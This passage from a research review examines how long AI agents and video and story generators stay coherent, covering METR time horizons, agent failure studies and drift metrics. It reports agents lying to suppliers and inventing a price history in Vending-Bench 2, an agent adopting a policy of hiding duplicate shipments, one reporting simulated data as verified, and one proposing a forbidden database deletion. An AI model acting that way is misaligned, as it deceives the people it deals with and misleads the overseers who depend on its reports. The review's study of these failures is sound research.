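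The claim may be true, but the measure is doubtful. It flags a run when the agent's last five tool calls are spread over many different tools and are more varied than they were five calls earlier. Reaching the threshold of 1.711 bits takes at least four different tools in five calls. An agent could do that in normal work by searching the web, reading a file, running a command and writing up the result. The measure would also fail to flag an agent that made the same call over and over. The 19% is therefore an uncertain estimate of how often agents break down.

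### Where errors enter a run

Wang and colleagues located the original error in 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering questions, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. If the chance of a fatal error were the same at every step, an agent that completes half of its attempts would make that error at a median of 42% of the way through its failed runs. This suggests that failures start early, although part of the difference comes from the method, which picks the earliest error that contributed to the failure. Agents can also carry on long after the error, as in the 81 turns of waiting for Alex Turner, and the extra turns make the error look earlier as a share of the run.

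Agents often have the feedback that should give them an advantage, but they rarely use it. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence available to the agents contradicted the error before the run failed, and they acted on it in only seven. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief. This finding is limited because the sample contains only failed runs, and a run in which the agent fixed its error would probably have succeeded and been left out. The annotations also came from a language model, which chose a step within one step of the human choice in 59% of the runs that had human labels.

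Going back to a saved point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restarted agent would have repeated it.

Coding agents can also fail after finding the right place to work. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, published 792 runs by coding agents. In nearly 80% of the failed runs by GPT-5.6 models, the agent had found the right files but fixed them incorrectly. Claude Fable 5 had touched the right files in only a quarter of its failed runs. Each model failed only a few times, so this is weak evidence at most. But agents with the same failure rate can fail for different reasons, and an agent that writes a bad fix in the right file has not necessarily lost track of its task.

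### When the goal changes

Goal drift is a separate problem from these mistakes. To test for it, Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions and then pressured them toward a competing one. All the models drifted to some extent. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra support from its harness, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

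Goal drift accompanied a growing tendency to continue patterns in the input as the input got longer. This resembles self-conditioning, so goal drift may be less distinct from other failures than its name suggests. But 100,000 tokens is less than 1% of an ordinary Vending-Bench run, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent would keep its goal for a simulated year.

A single broken rule can look more like inattention than goal drift. In one of HORIZON's examples, a user told an agent never to touch the payments part of a database, and the agent later proposed deleting an index there, even though the instruction was still in its input.

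The recent Vending-Bench 2 runs are harder to classify. Andon Labs caught Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lying to suppliers. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 claimed that its current supplier charged discounted prices, though the supplier had refused the discount. In another run, it invented a price history on day 200. A lie on day 6 looks more like a way of pursuing profit than a gradual change of goal. To show drift, we would need evidence that lies became more common over the year.

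Grok 4.7 also wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments. An agent that rereads its notes can keep following a bad decision like this for the rest of the year, long after the original reasoning is no longer in its input.

### Is it the model or the harness?

According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, the software around the model, called the harness, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. They list separating the model's contribution from the harness's as an open problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and found that adding more of this software doesn't consistently make agents more reliable.

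The evidence on memory tools is mixed. Khanal and colleagues used two harnesses, one of which let models save notes that then appeared in the prompt at every turn. On the longer tasks, the notes didn't help any of the ten models and made six worse. Kimi K2.5's partial credit fell by 0.14. In YC-Bench, however, using the scratchpad was the strongest predictor of success.

The most likely reason for the difference is that YC-Bench's harness removes old messages, so an agent that doesn't take notes loses the information in them. In the study by Khanal and colleagues, the history stayed in the input, and the notes mainly added text and used up steps. The YC-Bench result is also only a correlation, and models that run a business well may simply take more notes.

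Running each model in several harnesses can separate the model's influence from the harness's. Khanal and colleagues did this on a small scale. On the longer tasks, average partial credit ranged from 0.09 to 0.90 across models, while changing the harness moved it by at most 0.14. The model mattered far more in this comparison, but the harnesses differed only in their memory tool. A harness that divided up the work, checked each part and restarted failed attempts might have made a much bigger difference.

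A failure in the harness can also look like a failure of the model. In one set of 58 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In the dataset, 21 of these 25 failures are labelled as another agent's fault, most often the web-browsing agent's.

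Daily usage limits can also distort the results. In a trial run for their study, Khanal and colleagues found that three models on free accounts had reached their limits after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%.

Vending-Bench 2 offers some evidence that the models themselves have improved. Every model runs the same kind of business with the same kind of tools, so most of the rise in score from Claude Opus 4.6's $8,018 to GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 probably comes from the models. These scores are not comparable with those from the original Vending-Bench, because both the task and the tools changed.

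### Agents that run for days

An agent can work through a simulated year in far less than a year. The original Vending-Bench runs took only five to ten hours of real time. In Andon Labs' newer test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own businesses and run them in the real world.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a web browser and email, and the agents could create other agents. The agents ran the businesses for 77 hours without human help, and all 15 businesses lost money. For example, Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503.

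GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, and it sold nothing. An agent that did nothing for 77 hours would have ranked higher. Most new businesses run by people would probably also lose money in their first three days. The losses show that these agents couldn't make a quick profit under the test's rules, which banned unsolicited sales messages, but the losses are weak evidence about whether the agents stayed coherent.

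All 15 businesses also ran on Andon Labs' own platform, so the test can't separate the effects of the models from those of the harness. An agent that runs for 77 hours may also do less than 77 hours of dependent work. An agent that checks for orders once an hour for three days may take fewer steps than one that spends an afternoon writing software.

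## How is the length of tasks that agents can finish measured, and how fast is it growing?

An agent's running time is a poor guide to how much work it can do, so METR measures tasks by how long they take people. By its measurements, the 50% time horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, has grown from about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to as much as 27 hours for public models in November 2026. The chart of that growth is some of the best-known evidence about AI progress, and people disagree sharply about what it means.

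### From human times to a curve

METR's method has four steps:

1. Collect tasks that software can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues started with 170. One of the shortest, at three seconds, was to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. A 56-minute task was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
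2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task.
3. Run the agent on each task several times, and mark each run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length, and read off the lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

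The curve gives the chance p that the agent completes a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The parameter b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Similar tasks count for less, so sixteen variants of one exercise together have the weight of four separate tasks.

### What a 27-hour horizon means

With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55, so an agent with even odds at 27 hours would succeed about 35% of the time at 54 hours. The table shows what two slopes would imply for such an agent. A 160-hour task is about a month of full-time work.

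| Slope per doubling | 80% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.4 hours | 18% |
| 0.41 | 2.6 hours | 26% |

Both rows are illustrations, not measurements of a model with a 27-hour horizon. The slope of 0.6 is a round number close to 0.58, the slope implied by METR's (2026) horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 when it tried fitting one shared slope to all its models in March. METR's standard method, which fits a separate slope to each model, gave about 0.41 for Opus 4.6. The shared slope gave better predictions on tasks left out of the fit, so the first row is probably the better guide.

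A shallow slope can also exaggerate the 50% horizon of a strong model. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's results strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and when there are few long tasks to constrain it, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

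An agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time the agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go where a person would experiment and look things up.

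METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one, so an agent can't reach a long horizon by finishing many separate short tasks. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

The human times are also for people new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own code, the staff who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

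### How fast has the horizon grown?

Kwa and colleagues first released their paper in March 2025. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

Any single model's horizon is far less certain than the trend. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR (2026), a January reply to critics, quotes these figures, and its author, who also worked on the original paper, admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The trend is more reliable because models share the errors. If the tasks in the suite happen to be easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth from one model to the next hardly changes.

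Also in January 2026, METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but only because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. For recent years, the new suite showed faster growth:

| Suite and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
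| Original suite, since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Revised suite, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Revised suite, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The measured growth therefore depends a lot on the choice of tasks and the starting year. Estimated horizons for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower on the revised suite than on the earlier one, while GPT-5's was 55% higher. The models had not changed, but lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the measured growth faster.

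METR also changed the software it uses to run the agents. When it tested five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software, some horizons differed by about a third. Part of this was chance, but the software had some effect, since GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old one.

By then the suite, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours, was nearly too easy to measure the best agents. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the developer, Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran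 a few tests of its own, but they couldn't replace a suite of long tasks.

### The November 2026 update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimization, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

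A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth in a year. This is much shorter than the original seven months but longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. So the update is strong evidence that growth stayed fast through 2026, but not that it was still speeding up.

A rough check gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, slightly longer than 3.6. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and reached 27 hours over the next 20 months, which is 4.75 doublings. The gap between the two estimates doesn't mean much, because a trend line through many models needn't pass through the first and last of them, and the one-hour and 27-hour measurements come from different sets of tasks. The 3.6-month estimate is probably not precise to a tenth of a month.

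The new tasks also include open-ended ones, where models did worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These abilities are improving too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a rating like this has no natural unit, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time doesn't measure how fast judgment is improving.

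METR had already seen the same split in individual models. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

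### Are the human times right?

METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. Using tasks that had both an estimate and a timing, METR calculated that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Even a single timed attempt differs from the true length by more than a factor of three about one time in five.

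Errors this large inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks estimated to be longest tend to be ones whose length somebody overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, although the method is very uncertain.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that the human times are too long and that the graph can't be fixed. METR recruited many of the people it timed through its staff's professional network and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so people who worked slowly earned more. It also offered bonuses for speed and success, but the largest went only to the fastest person on each task. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

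Another flaw has the opposite effect, making models' horizons look too short. METR counts only people's successful attempts when it estimates how long tasks take, and people failed nearly half of their attempts at all but the very shortest tasks. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that including the failures would raise models' horizons by 28–47%. METR left the failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, according to the January reply to critics.

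METR's main defense is that errors in the task times need not change the growth rate. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. An expert might save a far larger share of the time on a long task than on a short one, which would make the true growth slower.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis mostly supports METR on this point. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

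Growth would still be fast even if this kind of error were fairly large. If the one-hour horizon of March 2025 was right but the 27-hour horizon should have been 13.5 hours, the horizon would have doubled every 5.3 months instead of every 4.2. For the doubling time to return to seven months, METR would have to be overestimating the length of the longest tasks by a factor of nearly four while getting the short ones right.

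### Which tasks, and who grades them?

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics. A different sample of tasks could often have doubled or halved a model's horizon. When METR dropped the 15% of tasks that are public, most horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them.

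*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time. Most were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems, which AI companies deliberately train their models to solve. Getting one or two more right would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, so a company could benefit without cheating.

Automatic grading makes this worse, because any task that software can grade can also be used for training. METR concedes in a reply to critics that it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fast doubling time may therefore be specific to work with easily checked answers.

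Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Witkin notes that few of the tasks penalize a single mistake and none involve other agents. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues reported that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, but they also found that success was rising at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. METR also accepts that scores drop substantially when people judge an agent's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

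Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that agents' time horizons are much shorter on the companies' own work than on METR-style measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) puts the leading models' METR-style 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes.

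Naam's 26.7 hours, however, comes from converting scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR's units, not from a METR measurement. METR's own result from November was up to 27 hours at 50% success, which would mean an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours if the slope is 0.6. That would be 27 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times.

Part of the remaining gap could be due to whose working time is used to measure a task's length. If OpenAI's figure refers to how long its own staff would need, insiders' 5- to 18-fold speed advantage over contractors would explain much of the gap. Employees may also give AI models vague or impossible tasks. Even so, a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can handle half of the day-long jobs in an office.

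*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports this caution. Hong tested six models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do, and none met the group's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. These are failures of judgment more than signs that the models had lost track of the work.

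### Coherence or general difficulty?

A long task can be hard because it has many dependent steps, or because the agent can't do some of those steps. METR describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, and its results suggest that the second reason matters a lot.

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task were a long chain of steps with a 50% chance of a random mistake somewhere, GPT-5 would have passed all of six runs on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Its success therefore depended mostly on which task it was given, which agrees with Zhao's point that tasks of the same length can differ widely in difficulty.

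Consistent failure doesn't rule out a loss of coherence, since an agent might lose track at the same point in every run. Consistent success is more informative because it shows that length alone wasn't a serious obstacle on a third of these tasks.

Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 METR tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

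The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at about four minutes, so some of its early doublings took relatively little improvement. This does not explain the later doublings, from half an hour upward. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential, but they warn that each extension to longer tasks will need the same check.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's logistic curve with exponential decay on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two curves rank the models in much the same way and give horizons of similar size, so changing the curve can't settle what the horizon measures. The study treats these horizons as summaries of success on one benchmark, not as measurements of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

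Isolating coherence requires making tasks longer without making any step harder, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals. METR's long and short tasks differ in much more than length. Speeding up a trading program takes specialist knowledge as well as persistence, while looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes little of either. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons to better reasoning, better tool use, greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, of which only the last two have much to do with coherence.

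A long horizon still requires some coherence. An agent that fixes a complex system must keep track of what it has already tried, even if its harness helps. But doubling the horizon doesn't mean doubling the number of dependent steps. If a new model has learned a programming library well enough to write in one go what takes a person a day, its horizon grows even though it takes fewer steps than its predecessor.

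## Can video, text and agents be measured on one scale?

No fixed conversion exists between seconds of video, tokens of text and hours of human work. A minute of video takes 80 steps for a model that generates 0.75 seconds at a time, whatever the video shows. A 10,000-word story is roughly 13,000 tokens. Even for agents, an hour of human work doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps, because software tasks tend to need more tool calls than document tasks that take a person the same time.

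Human working time is a poor common unit, even though people also make films and write stories, because the time a video takes depends on how it is made. A person with a camera can record a minute of waves in a minute, while an animator might need weeks to draw the same scene. A video model that can generate the waves would have a horizon of one minute or several weeks, depending on which person we compare it with. Neither figure has much to do with how hard it is to keep the picture stable.

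Video, text and agents also fail in different ways. Software can mark most agent tasks as passed or failed, but a video usually gets worse gradually, so someone has to decide at what point it has failed.

Growth rates are easier to compare, because doubling times are in months whether length is measured in seconds or tokens. Researchers can also compare the shapes of degradation curves, which plot quality or success against length for one fixed system.

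### METR's comparison of domains

The closest thing to a common scale is METR's July 2025 set of estimated 50% time horizons for several kinds of work besides software. METR relied mostly on published scores, which for many benchmarks consist of only one overall percentage per model. Its logistic curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, and one percentage can't determine both. So METR assumed the average slope from its own software tasks, about 0.6 per doubling of task length, and found the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's actual score.

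Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark take a person one minute and the other half take 16 minutes. A model that scores 50% gets a horizon of four minutes. A model that scores 90% gets about 92 minutes, which is far beyond the longest task. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed slope. If the true slope were 1.2, the same score would imply 36 minutes. METR warns about errors of this kind, although on its own software tasks the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method.

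Horizons on software, mathematics and science benchmarks ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Contest mathematics was among the fastest, doubling about every three months. In computer use, where an agent operates web pages or a desktop, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind.

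The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double. METR calculated this horizon differently, by converting the average distance between disengagements into driving time and multiplying by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). This assumes a constant hazard, as Ord did for software agents. A car that disengages once an hour on average has a half-life of 42 minutes. Drivers may use the system mainly where they know it works, so the estimate could be too long. But of all METR's figures, this one is closest to what we want for video, because it describes how long a continuous run lasts before it fails.

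The gaps between domains may not come from differences in coherence. OSWorld, a test of desktop use, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled. An agent that can't click accurately will fail short tasks as well as long ones.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. METR has since updated its software figures, but newer ones for the other domains are hard to find. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a survey from November 2026, still cites the 2025 range for computer use. The gap between software and computer use could easily have changed since then. If computer use had doubled every five months from July 2025 and software every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's latest update, the gap would have more than doubled by November 2026. For robots, Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best measure of a task.

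### Watching a long video is not making one

METR also looked at video understanding, in which a model watches existing footage and answers questions about it, and found that video length made little difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions and found no clear effect of length, even when it measured only the length of the parts relevant to each question.

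METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task. A question about a two-hour film may depend on only two or three moments in it. METR therefore left video understanding out of its main comparison. It also left out any benchmark where, for most models, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

This finding doesn't apply to generating video. In a question-answering test, the model's answer has no effect on the next frame. When a model generates a film, each chunk depends on the ones before it, so a film twice as long has twice as many dependent steps. A chart that put a 1,000-minute horizon for video understanding next to the few minutes that Genie 3's worlds last would be comparing two different abilities.

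### How researchers score drift

The usual drift score compares the end of a generated video with its beginning. *LongTake* (2026) measures the difference in image quality between the two and records its direction, since some videos improve. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) compares the colors of the first and last frames, and the amount of motion in the first and last five seconds. *StreamAV-Bench* (2026) compares the first and last 30 seconds and includes the sound, so it can detect sound and picture going out of sync.

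Comparing only the start and end of a video can miss a collapse in the middle, and it shows no drift in a video that looks terrible throughout. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) slides a three-second window along each video and reports how far the worst window falls below the best. In one-minute videos from the model SANA-WM-AR, average image quality was 0.691 in the first three seconds and 0.692 in the last three, but in a typical video the worst window was about 17% below the best.

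The window score doesn't depend on the order of the windows, so a video that improves gets the same score as one that decays. Longer videos also contain more windows, so they are more likely to include an unusually good or bad one. Xu and colleagues advise comparing these scores only between videos of similar length.

Scoring the whole video in segments gives more information. *HiAR* (2026) fits a line through the scores of five segments of a 20-second video. *LongForcing* (2026) scores one frame per second for a minute and compares each with the first five seconds. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation*, report image quality for each half minute of three-minute videos, with and without their two remedies:

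| Version | 0–30 s | 30–60 s | 60–90 s | 90–120 s | 120–150 s | 150–180 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without remedies | 0.609 | 0.549 | 0.480 | 0.405 | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| With remedies | 0.667 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.641 | 0.634 | 0.614 |

The model lost half its score at a fairly even pace without the remedies, and 8% with them. These scores are averages over many videos, so they can't show whether every video got worse slowly or a growing share of them failed suddenly.

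### Is the room still there?

*DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) points out that a clean picture doesn't show that a model remembers the scene. In tests of memory, the camera leaves a place and later returns. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) has the camera visit other places in between, and bases the score on how closely the new frames match those from the first visit. *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) takes its camera paths from real footage of 300 scenes, so every generated frame can be compared with a real one.

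A model can fail such a test because it forgot the room, took a wrong turn, or had already let the picture degrade. To isolate memory, *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives every model the same correct footage up to the last part of the return, and the model generates only the rest. Sinha and colleagues used clean histories in a similar way in their running-total experiment. In a second test, the models generate the whole trip themselves. A model's strengths could differ markedly between the two tests. Models generally did worse when the camera returned to a scene from a new angle than when it returned to a view they had already seen.

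Xu and colleagues build 3D reconstructions of the scene from before and after the camera turns back, and compare the two. This makes wrong turns matter less. They tested 12 models at three lengths, with these average scores out of 100 in first-person view:

| What the score covers | Up to 15 s | 15–30 s | 30–60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the user's commands | 82.6 | 83.8 | 79.6 |
| Visual quality and stability | 71.9 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
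| Memory of the scene | 65.4 | 54.5 | 41.3 |

Part of the visual decline comes from the scoring, because the score includes the window measure. But the difference between the first row and the last is large. A generated world can still respond well to the controls after it stops keeping what was behind the user consistent, so how long a single model stays coherent depends on which kind of coherence is measured.

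Results on short videos were a poor guide to results on long ones. On the shortest videos, Matrix-Game 3.0, from 2026, scored 73 for memory and its 2025 predecessor scored 55. On the longest, they scored 30 and 32. There were only 103 first-person memory cases across all three lengths, so the two-point difference means little, but the newer model's 18-point lead had disappeared.

### Scoring well by standing still

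A video that barely moves can score well on both consistency and drift. *TempoMaster* (2025) notes that VBench's scores for consistency and smooth motion favor videos with little movement. FramePack, for example, did much worse on motion quality with human judges than on VBench.

A common safeguard is to report the amount of motion as well, as *CaC* (2026) does, but a wandering camera or a collapsing picture can inflate the motion score. *Steady-Forcing* (2026) tested systems on nature scenes that should have had a fixed camera, and the system with the highest motion score had the least stable background. Comparing motion at the start and end of a video detects one that freezes halfway, but still gives a perfect score to one that never moved.

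A looping video can have plenty of motion and no drift, so a test must also require something that neither a frozen video nor a loop can provide, such as a series of different events or a route that the user chooses.

Some memory tests have safeguards against models that score well by freezing the video. In one set of paths in *Learning to Retrieve*, the camera keeps moving for 32 frames after its return, so a model can't do well by stopping there. When the camera returns to a familiar view, Si and colleagues exclude footage near the start of the generated part from comparison with the final frame, so a frozen video can't score well by matching its own first frame.

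### A common protocol

Chu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that most benchmarks report success at one fixed length, not how it changes with length. Wang and colleagues, who built the HORIZON benchmark, made a similar point about agents. Some newer tests vary the length. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) lengthened a task by adding slots for the agent to fill, and found that performance fell consistently across 13 models. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) plots a separate curve for each model.

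The protocol below combines parts of the tests already described with methods from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. No single source proposes all of it.

1. Choose a failure criterion for each medium before running anything. For video, it could be the main character turning into somebody else. For a story, it could be the first contradiction of an earlier fact, and for an agent, the first harmful action that it can't undo.
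2. Set a task that a static or repetitive output would fail, and keep the steps equally hard throughout. Otherwise a rise in failures may only mean that the later steps are harder.
3. Run one fixed system many times, with several runs of each prompt. Record when each rollout first fails, or how long it had lasted when the test ended.
4. Plot the share of rollouts that have not yet failed against length.
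5. Report the half-life, the hazard rate at different stages, and how often the system recovers from a failure. Use the medium's own units, such as seconds, tokens or actions.
6. Repeat the test on later models, and compare doubling times and curve shapes across media.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) already uses much of this method. It follows agents for up to 20 steps, records when each one makes a decision that ends its run, and plots the share that have not yet done so.

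Each prompt needs several runs because a mix of easy and hard prompts can make the hazard seem to fall, as it can with METR's tasks. Zhao notes that demographers have known about this effect for decades.

Recovery needs to be measured separately because a survival curve stops at the first failure. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the quality of two models' videos dipped at around five seconds and then partly recovered. A survival curve with a strict enough failure criterion would count those videos as failed from then on.

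Chu and colleagues also recommend publishing complete logs of each run and the exact version of the test. Other researchers could then apply a different failure criterion without repeating the runs.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher generates ten videos and plans to watch each for 60 seconds. Five fail, at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds. Two are still fine at 25 seconds when the connection drops, and three are still fine at 60 seconds when the test ends.

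The standard method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each video for as long as the researcher could observe it. At each failure, it multiplies the share surviving so far by the fraction of the observed videos that got through:

| Time of failure | Videos under observation | Share surviving afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 | 90% |
| 20 s | 9 | 80% |
| 30 s | 6 | 67% |
| 40 s | 5 | 53% |
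| 50 s | 4 | 40% |

The number of videos under observation falls from nine to six because one failed at 20 seconds and two were interrupted at 25. The estimated half-life is 50 seconds, when the share surviving first falls below half. The estimate would have been 30 seconds if the researcher had either counted the two interrupted videos as failures or discarded all five videos that never failed.

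The ten videos ran for a total of 380 seconds and had five failures, an average hazard of 1.3% per second. If two of the five failed videos had recovered ten seconds later, the recovery rate would be 40%. In a test where fewer than half the videos fail, the survival curve never falls to 50%, so it gives no half-life, but the researcher can still report the average time survived within the first 60 seconds. For these ten videos, that average is 43 seconds.

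Ten videos are far too few for a real test, because the 95% confidence interval for the share surviving 50 seconds runs from about 10% to 70%.

The method also assumes that the interrupted videos were no more likely to fail than the rest. A dropped connection probably doesn't violate this assumption, but an agent may hit its step limit because it was stuck and kept retrying. Counting that run as "not yet failed" would make the estimated half-life too long. There is a separate problem when a run ends early because the agent finished the job, since we can't tell how it would have handled a longer one. It is therefore better to test agents on work with no natural end, such as running a simulated shop, or on tasks that all have the same number of steps.

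### Comparing the results

Suppose the researcher repeats the test on models released a year apart, and others do the same for stories and agents. These figures are also invented:

| Medium | Half-life of older model | Half-life of newer model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 25 seconds | 50 seconds | 12 months |
| Stories | 8,000 words | 32,000 words | 6 months |
| Agents | 40 actions | 320 actions | 4 months |

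We can't compare 50 seconds of video with 320 agent actions, but we can compare how fast each length grew. The agents' half-life doubled three times as often as the video model's. We can also compare the shapes of the survival curves by dividing the length that 80% of rollouts survive by the length that 50% survive. Under a constant hazard, this ratio is about a third in any medium. In the ten videos it was 0.4 (20 seconds divided by 50), and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

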